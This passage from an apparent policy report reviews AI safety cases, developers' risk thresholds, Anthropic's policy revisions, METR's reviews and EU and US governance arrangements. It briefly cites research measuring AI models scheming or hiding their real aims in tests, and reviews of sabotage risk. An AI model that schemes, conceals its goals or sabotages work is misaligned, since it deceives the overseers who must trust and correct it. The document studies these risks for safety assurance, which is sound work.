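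Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by some researchers to write a separate safety case for each stage of development, such as the first stage of training. They argue that the evaluation should cover the whole system because decisions at one stage affect the others. They accept some analysis of components, noting that ordinary safety cases often include it, but object when nobody combines the conclusions about the parts.

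In their own example, they argue that a model will not lead to catastrophe by considering two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its real aims. For each, they gather evidence from development, deployment and later use. As an example of risk reduction, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Engineers would then have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. For grave harms, a rate of just under 1% would be far too high, so most of the argument would have to depend on other safeguards. The evidence comes from published research on several systems, so the example shows how to organise a safety case but not whether any particular model would pass.

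Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe how a whole-system case could fit together. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded: the case weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, connects technical claims to social ones, and starts from established safety practice. It has four linked arguments:

| Argument | What it would cover for the dosing assistant |
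|---|---|
| Ethics | Whether patients and staff accept the trade-offs, such as slower treatment in return for fewer errors |
| System safety | The checker, the pharmacist and the hazards on the ward |
| Model for a specific purpose | Whether training and test data suit the task of proposing doses |
| General-purpose model | The developer's tests of what the model can do and how its built-in safeguards hold up |

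This arrangement lets one organisation supply an argument that another builds on, which RobotCorp needed and could not get. It also shows where each safety requirement comes from. In one example, an AI recommends treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors know that a patient with high blood pressure should not get a drug that raises it further, so the developers penalise that recommendation in training. Someone checking the model can trace the penalty back to the clinical hazard. However, Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that safety cases work, so AI developers who followed York's advice would still rely largely on engineers' judgement.

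*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* departs further from traditional safety cases. Based on a review of 112 studies, it proposes a set of standard claims, arguments and kinds of evidence, and four patterns that developers can reuse. The patterns cover properties discovered during testing, comparisons with an existing system when nobody knows the right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds.

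Allowing for discoveries is sensible, as long as developers then test them as predictions on new cases. For example, if the hospital finds during testing that the model handles children's doses better than adults', it needs to confirm this on new prescriptions.

The comparison pattern needs similar care. If junior doctors get one dose in 100 wrong and the assistant gets one in 200 wrong, the assistant makes half as many errors, but they may be different errors, including some that pharmacists are not used to catching. Perhaps nobody has ever shown that the doctors' error rate was acceptable, either.

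### Do developers set thresholds in advance?

A developer has to decide how much of a dangerous ability is too much, and what test result would show that a model has reached that level. Companies have often published the level before testing a model, usually described in words. The corresponding test result is harder to determine in advance, and the pass rate used in Google DeepMind's safety case, for example, was arbitrary. The company's September 2025 safety framework included levels for this kind of risk, but the company called them illustrative and published the framework after the safety case.

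Anthropic set a threshold in advance and later acted on it. Its October 2024 policy required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it applied the protections. The threshold had not changed, but Anthropic had weakened one of the protections eight days before the release. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists a revision, dated 14 May 2025, after which the company's security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

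Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, changed the policy much more, introducing regular risk reports and rules for outside review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. By July the policy was at version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

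Companies have good reason to revise a badly chosen threshold when they learn something about their models. If they published the date they set each threshold beside the dates of the tests, outsiders could check that they had not changed it to suit the results.

Anthropic's risk reports are closer than most published research to safety cases that support real decisions, and outsiders have reviewed them with better access than Barrett's team had. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's separate *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low. METR saw non-public material and still did not think the report adequately supported this claim. METR was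 criticizing the argument, not claiming that the risk was high.

### What current rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. The code's chapter on safety and security comes close to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. When they release a model, they must give regulators a report that justifies the decision and describes foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold.

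These requirements support advance prediction more than testing parts separately. A company has to state what it will measure and what thresholds it will apply, but it can do so for the model as a whole. It also chooses the thresholds itself, so how strict the requirements are depends largely on whether regulators will reject lenient ones.

The United States relies on a looser agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

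The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the government and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding and gives the end of December as the deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. By then, each company must also set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety, though it faces no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies therefore have to hire auditors before they have to agree on standards for the controls those auditors will examine.
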